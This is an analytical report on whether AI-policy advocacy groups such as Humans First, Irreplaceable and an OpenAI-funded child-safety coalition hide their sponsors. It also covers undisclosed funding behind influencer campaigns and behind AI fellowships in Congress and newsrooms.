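A high-school student founded Encode, and the group listed its donors on its website. Other campaigns have asked people to join without telling them who set the group up or who pays for it. Critics call such a group a front, meaning an organisation that presents itself as independent although an undisclosed sponsor created or runs it. They also accuse sponsors of astroturfing, which is making a sponsored campaign look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens.

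Both sides of the AI dispute may be tempted to set up front groups. People worried about extinction have money and experts but few marchers. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, most of them men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. AI companies have a different problem, since few parents will take advice on child safety from a company whose chatbot features in lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

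To judge whether a group is a front, outsiders can look at who incorporated it, who funds it and picks its leaders, what recruits were told before they signed up, and whether members can change what it does. Most of these signs prove little alone. Charities often set up new organisations and lend them staff and money until they can manage without help, and most campaigns begin with founders whom nobody elected. Hiding donors doesn't prove that a group is a front either, because it may still be open about who runs it and what it wants.

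Whether a sponsored group is a front depends mostly on what recruits were told about the funder. If a company announces on the first day that it pays for everything, the coalition depends on the company but deceives nobody. Members' control over the group is harder to observe, and usually becomes visible only in a dispute between them and the sponsor.

### Humans First

In January 2026 Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the organisation that became Humans First. Zhang is managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does research and policy work on AI risk, and Agarwal worked there on special projects. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes NBC News as reporting that CAIS had "incubated" the group and lent it money, to be repaid once the group had raised donations from individuals.

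CAIS also helped choose the leaders. Its staff asked several people in AI safety who could run a conservative wing. One of them, the former Tea Party organiser Brendan Steinhauser, recommended Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing.

The idea came partly from Joe Allen, who has written and edited for Steve Bannon's *War Room* and was summing up his own views on AI as "Humans First" by May 2025. He wanted a movement that would bring Bannon's audience together with disaffected liberals, and says he began discussing it with Zhang and CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, that summer. Allen has never believed that AI will lead to collective ruin. He thought the "doomers" exaggerated, but that their warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on. So CAIS found a conservative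 who already objected to AI, for partly religious reasons, and lent the money for an organisation, rather than inventing a conservative objection and hiring someone to voice it.

Humans First launched publicly in March as a "nonpartisan social movement" for "everyday people". Jordan Schachtel called it a front for effective altruists the same month in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He wrote that Zhang and Agarwal had not advertised their jobs at CAIS, that the founders were missing from the group's website, and that its Instagram account had consisted almost entirely of staff from EA-aligned organisations. He also wrote that the two men had incorporated a companion lobbying group two months after the first.

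Transformer's reporting supports Schachtel on who incorporated the group, but only his own account supports his claims about the website and Instagram. If he is right about the website, Humans First met the definition of a front group when it launched, because CAIS had created it and the public pitch did not mention CAIS. Schachtel also claims that the group's real purpose was censorship, but he has much less evidence for this. He cites no document or statement in which Humans First asks for control over what AI systems may say. In May the group published a letter, signed by more than 60 Trump loyalists, asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. That request is about dangerous models and is close to what one would expect from an organisation with CAIS's concerns. Jason Hausenloy, CAIS's policy lead, has said in a personal capacity that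 Humans First is aligned with CAIS's mission.

The critics trace the money to Moskovitz. Schachtel says Coefficient Giving has given CAIS more than $12 million, and Transformer reports more than $10.5 million in grants between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer answered in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Moskovitz had not donated to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. "I don't know who he is."

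Kremer's denial may well be accurate, and the critics have not shown that any of Moskovitz's money reached Humans First. But supporters mainly needed to know about CAIS. In August Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid CAIS's loan, and she declined to say how large it was. Humans First didn't answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Transformer discloses in the middle of the article that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder, so readers can take that into account.

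### The April split

A month after a meeting in a New York church hall meant to show left and right working together, Humans First announced that it would become a conservative group chaired by Kremer. Its progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan had been good in theory, but that the left and the right operate differently and use different language. Transformer's reporting suggests that outside criticism also played a significant role, since the critics included Sacks and Andreessen, who both have influence with the president.

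The Dossier declared itself vindicated. Schachtel argued that members of a genuine movement would revolt if it switched from bipartisan to conservative over a weekend, and that Humans First had done so without any internal backlash. The test is sensible, but he got the result partly wrong, since Allen, whom he had described as a co-founder, left over the split. Still, Allen couldn't stop the change, and Transformer's account of it mentions no vote or consultation of supporters. A few people at the top seem to have decided, as they do in many young advocacy groups, including sincere ones.

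The group now looks more like Kremer's than CAIS's. It has hired six advisers and staff, many of them veterans of Trump's campaigns or administration, and begun campaigning against data centres. The campaign doesn't prove independence, because blocking data centres might also appeal to someone who wants to slow AI down. The hires are better evidence, since people with long careers in Trump's politics seem unlikely to take instructions from a San Francisco research charity. The main reason to doubt the group's independence is the unpaid loan.

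### What the protesters knew

On 18 July, as part of Humans First's National Day of Protest, more than 30 people in Kenilworth, New Jersey, protested against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Progressives considering attending had already written to her with concerns about the group's conservative ties. The other protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name.

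So Humans First had told local people too little about itself, but it had not created their anger. Residents had been fighting the data centre at council meetings, and Transformer found no record that Humans First paid for the Facebook advertisements Spaziani noticed. A Republican consultant's claim that the group had posted AI-generated photographs of protesters was apparently false.

Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), relaying a review by Fox News Digital, argues that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists are behind Humans First. One piece of evidence is that an Illinois Green Party chapter was organising a protest near Chicago. But Humans First listed that chapter on its own website, which fits better with a group that lets local organisers sign themselves up than with a hidden network. The review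 also found that few people attended several protests billed as "huge". The more serious finding is that the incorporation records list CAIS staff as the group's initial employees.

The accusers also have sponsors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that by August Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and hides its donors. Townhall's article includes posts by the Innovation Council, one of which mocks the turnout. The accusers' interest in discrediting the group is a reason to check their allegations, but it doesn't change the incorporation records.

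Humans First also says it represents conservatives, or the MAGA base. Sources familiar with the administration told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that the administration was not aligned with the group, and one said nobody in it had access to or influence in the White House. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, replied that its people had supported Trump from the beginning and that the president would come to understand what his base wants.

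Some evidence supports Barron. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, almost the same share as among Democrats. Kremer prefers an AI Policy Institute poll in which 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails, but that institute receives money from Tallinn's fund, so Pew's figure is safer to rely on. Neither poll shows that conservatives chose Humans First to speak for them.

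### Irreplaceable

Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the Sunrise Movement climate campaign, was one of the organisers of the March meeting in New York. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* cites reporting by The Atlantic that by late summer he was a strategist for a new group called Irreplaceable while also working at CAIS. Irreplaceable launched on 28 August. It may be the progressive organisation that Humans First promised to spin out, since the timing and at least one of the people fit. But Protos doesn't make that connection, and McCoy was no longer with the left-wing project by August.

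Irreplaceable calls itself a "people-powered movement" of "everyday Americans, coming together to take our future back" on its home page. Neither that page nor its published plan mentions CAIS. Its privacy page refers to an Education Fund and an Action Fund, which suggests the common pairing of a charity with a lobbying group. Protos found no donors named on any of Irreplaceable's public pages.

The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced a group of new "AI Safety Communicators", including Ornstein, to the effective altruism community and described Irreplaceable as originating from CAIS. The description came from neither CAIS nor Irreplaceable, and "originating" could mean that CAIS supplied anything from the idea to the full budget. Still, people inside the movement were told something about the group's origins that a student would not have learned from its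 home page. Protos quotes no reply from Irreplaceable.

The group is much more open about its aims. Its home page lists a say, a stake and a slowdown, and defines the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose "existential risks to humans and the planet". Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for federal legislation that "draws a hard line against catastrophic risk". The page for its October walkout quotes someone who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Someone who arrives because of an electricity bill can therefore see what else the group wants, so the Trojan horse charge doesn't fit.

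It is less clear how much of the agenda recruits can change. The plan for 2026 is to turn people's anger about layoffs, electric bills and children's safety into political power. In 2027 the group would bring unions, parents, nurses and faith leaders together to "develop a shared federal agenda on AI". But the headings of that agenda were on the website from the start, and the group wants every politician to endorse them by 2028. Partners may fill in the details of the say and the stake, but one that wanted to drop the slowdown would probably have to leave.

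Protos reported that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week ahead of walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Each organiser would cover about a dozen large campuses and run a programme for digital creators. Protos quoted a sceptic who called this astroturfing. Pay alone doesn't justify the word, because unions and political parties also pay organisers. It would fit better if Irreplaceable paid the students who walk out, or hid from them that the organisers were paid, but Protos doesn't show that it did either.

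The partners make it harder to call the walkout a CAIS production. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the 20 October event, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. These organisations existed before Irreplaceable and can withdraw their names at any time. They also have the best claim to know who pays for the campaign they are joining.

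Irreplaceable says openly that it wants to stop dangerous AI but is secretive about its funding. Whether it is also a front depends on how far CAIS directs it, and one shared strategist and a sentence in an announcement are not enough evidence to tell.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The industry's clearest case began in 2025, when OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a Californian children's AI safety bill that the advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* recounts. The two organisations then promoted competing ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged these into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI's support was public from that day. The measure would require age checks and parental controls and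 ban advertising aimed at children.

The San Francisco Standard reported on OpenAI's undisclosed role in the coalition. According to Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog relays the Standard's findings, three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee behind the coalition on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was the only funder. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its home page nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI.

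Common Sense Media met groups opposed to the ballot measure in February, and the measure's backers put it on hold to negotiate with the state legislature instead, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. Several later said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. A non-profit leader said the affair had left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

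The Standard found the coalition's priorities vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that left probably did so because OpenAI was the sponsor. The people asking for their endorsement had kept that from them.

They had good reason to care, because OpenAI had a direct financial interest in how California writes its rules on children and chatbots. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined child-safety and civil society groups that month in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

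In OpenAI's defense, Common Sense Media did write the Act, so the line in the emails was more incomplete than false. The coalition's name was also almost identical to that of a measure whose sponsors had announced themselves in January, so a careful recipient might have made the link. The company has not hidden its work on the Act in public. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told KQED that the partnership had great appeal, and when OpenAI later urged Newsom to sign another youth safety bill, SB 1119, it cited its work on the Act as part of its record.

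But a busy non-profit shouldn't have to infer a sponsor from a resemblance between names, and the press missed the connection too. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a local television report in which OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if parents had started it and OpenAI had joined later. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group, and the label fits because the sponsor's lawyers created it, the sponsor paid for all of it, and the recruits say nobody told them about the sponsor.

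Humans First comes close to being a front in its incorporation and early funding, but its leaders knew where it came from. Kremer had dealt with CAIS's network from the start, even if the protesters in Kenilworth had not.

### Creators for hire

Sponsors can also use an individual's credibility. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. Its client was Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) affiliate of Leading the Future. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article drawing on reporting by Taylor Lorenz for WIRED, says the brief came with sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!" The agency looked for women whose audiences leaned left. The videos were not supposed to disclose the funding. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican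 operative answered.

The choice of audience makes the lack of disclosure worse. Left-leaning viewers would probably discount a message about beating China if they knew that AI investors had paid for it, and they had no reason to suspect this in a video about family life. A viewer would have thought that a person she liked had become worried about China. The campaign also had no members who could change its course.

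The US rules on this come from the Federal Trade Commission, whose Endorsement Guides explain how the legal ban on deceptive business practices applies to paid recommendations. Creators should clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection with an advertiser, such as payment, that viewers wouldn't expect and that might change how much they trust the recommendation. The notice must be hard to miss and easy to understand, so a line that viewers see only after clicking to expand a description is not enough. Advertisers and their agencies can be liable too.

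The Federal Trade Commission wrote its endorsement guides for commercial advertising. They define a product broadly enough to include a company or an industry, so the Commission could argue that a paid video praising American AI companies is an endorsement. But a video warning that AI may kill everyone promotes nothing for sale, and arguably neither does one about Chinese competition. The Commission also has little authority over genuine charities. Whatever the law requires, the reasoning behind the guides also applies to political persuasion, because viewers give a friend's opinion more weight than an advertisement's.

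ControlAI should meet the same standard in the YouTube videos it sponsors by having each presenter say on screen that an organisation campaigning against superintelligence paid for the video.

The Future of Life Institute's advertising shows that a sponsor can be open about its role and still get its message out. In February 2026 it launched an $8 million campaign called Protect What's Human, and one of the first reports, *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), named the institute as the funder. One advertisement asks whether children will still grow up with human friends and teachers, and another praises the hands that built America. The passages Combs quotes don't mention extinction, even though the institute had organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence a few months earlier. Anyone who looks up the funder will quickly find the petition, but someone who only sees the advertisement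 may not learn of it.

CAIS has become more open about its own part in such work. On 3 October the Team Human campaign brought together creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers to call for a global slowdown in AI development. CAIS said in a press release that the campaign had its support, and the signature form on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* states that CAIS will deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. But "support" could mean anything from building the website to paying the presenters, and viewers would most want to know about any payment.

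## Who knew who paid the AI fellows in Congress, agencies and newsrooms?

AI safety donors also pay the salaries of people who are not campaigners. Some work for senators, some in federal agencies and some as reporters. They hold fellowships, which are temporary posts funded by an outside organisation, and do much the same work as colleagues paid by the Senate or the newspaper. A constituent who meets a Senate aide has little reason to wonder who pays the aide.

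### How an outside-funded fellowship works

The best-known AI fellowship in Washington is the Horizon Fellowship, run by the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 group, which describes the process.

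Horizon selects fellows before they have a host office. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. From January to March, those selected take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. They look for a host in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Offices can turn down any fellow.

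Horizon starts paying a full salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer. A standard fellow gets $130,000 for a year, a junior fellow $78,000 and a senior fellow at least $190,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The host supervises and directs all the work, and an office short of technical staff gets a full-time specialist for free.

The organisation that pays the fellows decides who enters the pool and what they learn before they start, while the office decides what they do each day. A funder that wanted to influence policy through a fellowship would therefore have to do it mainly through selection and training.

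### The ethics rules

Congress and the agencies have separate rules for people on outside salaries. To work full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year, someone the government doesn't pay must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must also tell the Senate Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. For a Horizon fellow, the supervisor would name Horizon as the payer, regardless of which foundation gave Horizon the money.

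In its guidance, the House ethics committee allows outside fellowships that mainly serve to educate the fellow. It tells offices not to give fellows duties that would benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge.

Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the outside employer can keep paying them. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars these staff from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their outside employer's. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, joined the government under this Act. He defended his appointment in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, saying that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that President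 Trump had hired AI experts in the same way.

These rules deal mostly with financial interests. A foundation that wants stricter AI laws for the public's sake makes no money when a bill passes, and it isn't clear whether the House would count the passage of a policy the foundation prefers as a benefit to it. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says enforcement is also weak and has asked Congress to add safeguards to its fellowship programmes.

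### What Politico reported

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows and, according to Politico, had "effectively created" Horizon that year.

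Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to develop AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed requiring companies to get licences to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

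Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network's focus on existential risk would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought lawmakers might adopt the network's policies without knowing about its conflicts of interest.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it.

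Later retellings combined several accusations. In Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That description combines claims that the funding was secret, that it created a conflict of interest and that the fellows changed policy. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

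### Was the funding secret?

Politico took much of its story from public web pages, so "covertly" is too strong. Horizon's site showed where fellows worked, and the biography of Blumenthal's fellow mentioned OpenAI. Open Philanthropy stated on a public page that fellows would help to draft legislation. Horizon also appears in the U.S. Senate's public list of fellowships, *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026).

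Both organisations were less open about amounts. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Seven weeks later he gave more detail in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Open Philanthropy had first incubated the fellowship, because he had no charity of his own, and had then given launch grants. The magazine put Horizon's spending in its first independent year at $2.66 million and named two other donors, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

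David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. He asked Politico's readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that seemed independent. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, since a Senate colleague who heard someone called "a Horizon fellow" would learn nothing about Moskovitz or catastrophic risk. But Horizon had a practical reason to exist, because somebody had to recruit and train the fellows.

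Nobody has established what the senators knew. Their offices certainly knew that Horizon was paying the fellows, because the offices weren't paying them. None of the offices whose replies Politico printed said whether they knew who was funding Horizon.

### Was there a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who ran POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. By that standard, Horizon had a conflict, because its funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted Washington to deal with catastrophic AI risk and expected fellows to help draft legislation, and several fellows went to offices that were writing AI law.

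But the same test would catch many respectable programmes. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity with views on health policy, has long paid for medical professionals to spend a year on Capitol Hill. It's better to treat the test as a reason to tell the office and the public who the funder is than as grounds for a ban.

Stretton also described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates the facts, because Horizon is not an AI company and most of its fellows weren't on leave from one. He was thinking of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those ties would create a financial conflict only if the policies that fellows worked on benefited the two companies. Raji argued that licensing would benefit them by shutting out smaller rivals. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies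 most, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Economists could defend either view of licensing, so a financial conflict is possible but unproven.

The question of a conflict of interest is more direct for Blumenthal's fellow, because the senator's plan would have regulated OpenAI, the fellow's previous employer. Zwetsloot pointed out to the Chronicle that former employees can be a company's harshest critics. But if the fellow had kept shares in OpenAI, he would have had a personal conflict whatever Open Philanthropy's interests were. Politico did not report whether he had kept any shares.

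### Did the fellows steer policy towards extinction risk?

The evidence for this claim is thinner. At least two Horizon fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, which shows they had access. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Josh Hawley, the Republican who wrote the plan with him, isn't on Politico's list of senators with fellows, so the idea evidently had support that didn't depend on Horizon.

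Several hosts described work that had little to do with extinction. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. The House Science Committee said its fellow served the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. Offices have an interest in playing down a fellow's influence, but these accounts are specific enough that other staff could contradict them. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle about fellows who checked AI tools for fairness, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

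The best evidence of steering concerns how fellows were selected. In a Google document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the programme no longer included the invitation. An applicant who worried about extinction would have felt more welcome than one who thought the idea absurd, so the first fellows probably leaned towards the funder's concerns even if nobody screened for them. An effective altruism job board still lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks".

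Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who was not a Horizon fellow, was responsible for the most secretive behaviour in Politico's story. In April 2023 he emailed an AI licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND, which had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, explained the request by saying the proposal wasn't final. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is decent evidence that people in Open Philanthropy's network pressed for rules on catastrophic risk and that some senators listened. It supports the charge against the network much better than the charge against the fellows.

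The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in November 2025, noting in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows had at times worked on policies that matter to effective altruists, and that many in the movement favour limits on selling advanced chips to China. But many people who have never worried about extinction also favour those limits, on national security grounds. To show that a fellow steered an office, a critic would need to find one that changed its position after the fellow arrived and had no other good reason to do so.

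### Older schemes and company money

Outside organizations paid for congressional staff long before Horizon existed. The American Political Science Association's *Fellowship FAQs* mentions fellows whose sponsors include the Asia Foundation and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. TechCongress, a non-profit founded by a former Democratic aide, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices. Victoria Houed, one of its fellows, worked for the Speaker of the House and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). So Horizon's fellows are not unusual in doing consequential work while an outside organization pays them.

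Weak disclosure isn't new either. POGO's investigation *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* found that fellows paid by outside organizations did not always disclose who paid them. It includes the case of Peter Winokur, who joined Senator Harry Reid's office as a fellow in 2001, stayed for almost four years, wrote legislation and met lobbyists.

In defending Horizon, both Zwetsloot and Levine had pointed to the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that technology companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through the AAAS. The money went to a special AI group of six fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the group's budget, by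 the AAAS's figures, and scientific foundations, other non-profits and individuals paid the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Neither Google nor OpenAI had funded an AAAS technology programme before.

These companies had a clearer conflict of interest than Open Philanthropy, because the laws under discussion would apply to them directly. But they paid only about a third of the cost, and the AAAS had been running science fellowships for decades before they got involved. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, shows that Heinrich and Rounds were among the senators who took an AAAS fellow, so each had one adviser paid through Horizon and another paid partly by AI companies. An office that listens to both may be better informed than one with neither, if it knows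 who pays for each.

Industry also reaches congressional staff in cheaper ways. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in June 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Some of the aides worked for members central to AI legislation, and the companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Aides on such a trip at least know whom they are meeting.

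### Horizon today

Horizon has grown several times over since Politico's story. It has placed more than 80 fellows in full-time posts since 2022 and plans to place 35 more in 2026, according to a January 2026 job advert on MisuJob. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. If the fellows did bring a shared outlook to Washington, it would matter more now that most of them stay in policy and government work.

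Its funding is also larger and harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles US tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million in a single grant, or 39% of the total. The National Philanthropic Trust came next with $7.5 million, followed by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with $6.5 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends where it should go. The filings name only the sponsoring charity, so they don't identify the original donors of up to $14 million. Moskovitz may or may not have given some of that money.

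Horizon has published some safeguards. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that its fundraising policy requires independence from donors and that it refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. He said it also avoids taking policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda. The donor adviser Founders Pledge cites Horizon's bipartisan advisory board as a strength in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. These rules address influence over fellows more than disclosure to the people they work with. The 2027 call lists past hosts and exact salaries but no donors, so applicants would have to look elsewhere to learn who would fund their salaries.

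Founders Pledge argues for giving to Horizon because the government is short of technical staff and better-informed officials can avoid both too much and too little regulation. Its case doesn't mention extinction. This is some evidence against a hidden aim, because one would expect such an aim to appear in a pitch to donors.

### Reporters on an outside salary

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022, places fellows in newsrooms much as Horizon places them in government. Applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and with newsrooms. Fellows take a three-month course and spend nine months reporting at a host outlet. Salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, and past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. The programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

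Open Philanthropy is Tarbell's largest donor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found from Tarbell's disclosures that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other funders, including the EA Infrastructure Fund and several individuals.

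A dispute over this money broke out in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of them was the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a note to the article about the connection. OpenAI objected to who paid the author. Tani does not report that it identified any error in the story, and the company declined to comment.

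OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The article was about a group that indirectly helped pay its author, Tarbell lists its donors publicly, and NBC should have told readers from the start. This doesn't show that the article was biased. People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. NBC has also since reported that the Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First, which did not help the AI safety movement.

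The Examiner also complained more broadly about the fellows' choice of subjects. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it did not compare them with the work of other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about both. The subjects it found suspicious include deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, cheating and the energy that data centres use. Those are mostly the present harms that Raji feared effective altruists would crowd out. It would be inconsistent for the same donors to draw Congress's attention away from bias in AI and the press's attention towards it.

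The stronger argument is that the money changes the amount of AI coverage. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs. When an outlet is cutting staff, reporters it gets for free and who are allowed to write only about AI will shift its coverage towards AI, even if each article is fair. Tani thought editors should hesitate before accepting such reporters. He said Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow and published none of the fellow's work. He asked a leading expert on media ethics in non-profits for a view, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

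### What readers are told

Outlets that use Tarbell's money don't all disclose it the same way. Articles that Tarbell supports with a reporting grant can end with a line saying so, which The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* quotes while attacking the centre. The Dossier is right that most readers have never heard of Tarbell. The line actively discloses the immediate funder, but readers have to look up Tarbell to find out about Moskovitz. The Dossier also divides Tarbell's spending by the number of stories to get its headline figure and treats the result as the price of a slant. A grant for a long investigation may cover months of work, so the average shows little about what the money was for.

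Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, tells readers about the relationship whenever it reports on its funders or interviews their employees, a policy set out in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. This works better than a standard disclosure line because the notice appears where the funding could matter, as the note in the NBC article eventually did. The newsletter Understanding AI told its subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* when they took over a reporter's salary from Tarbell.

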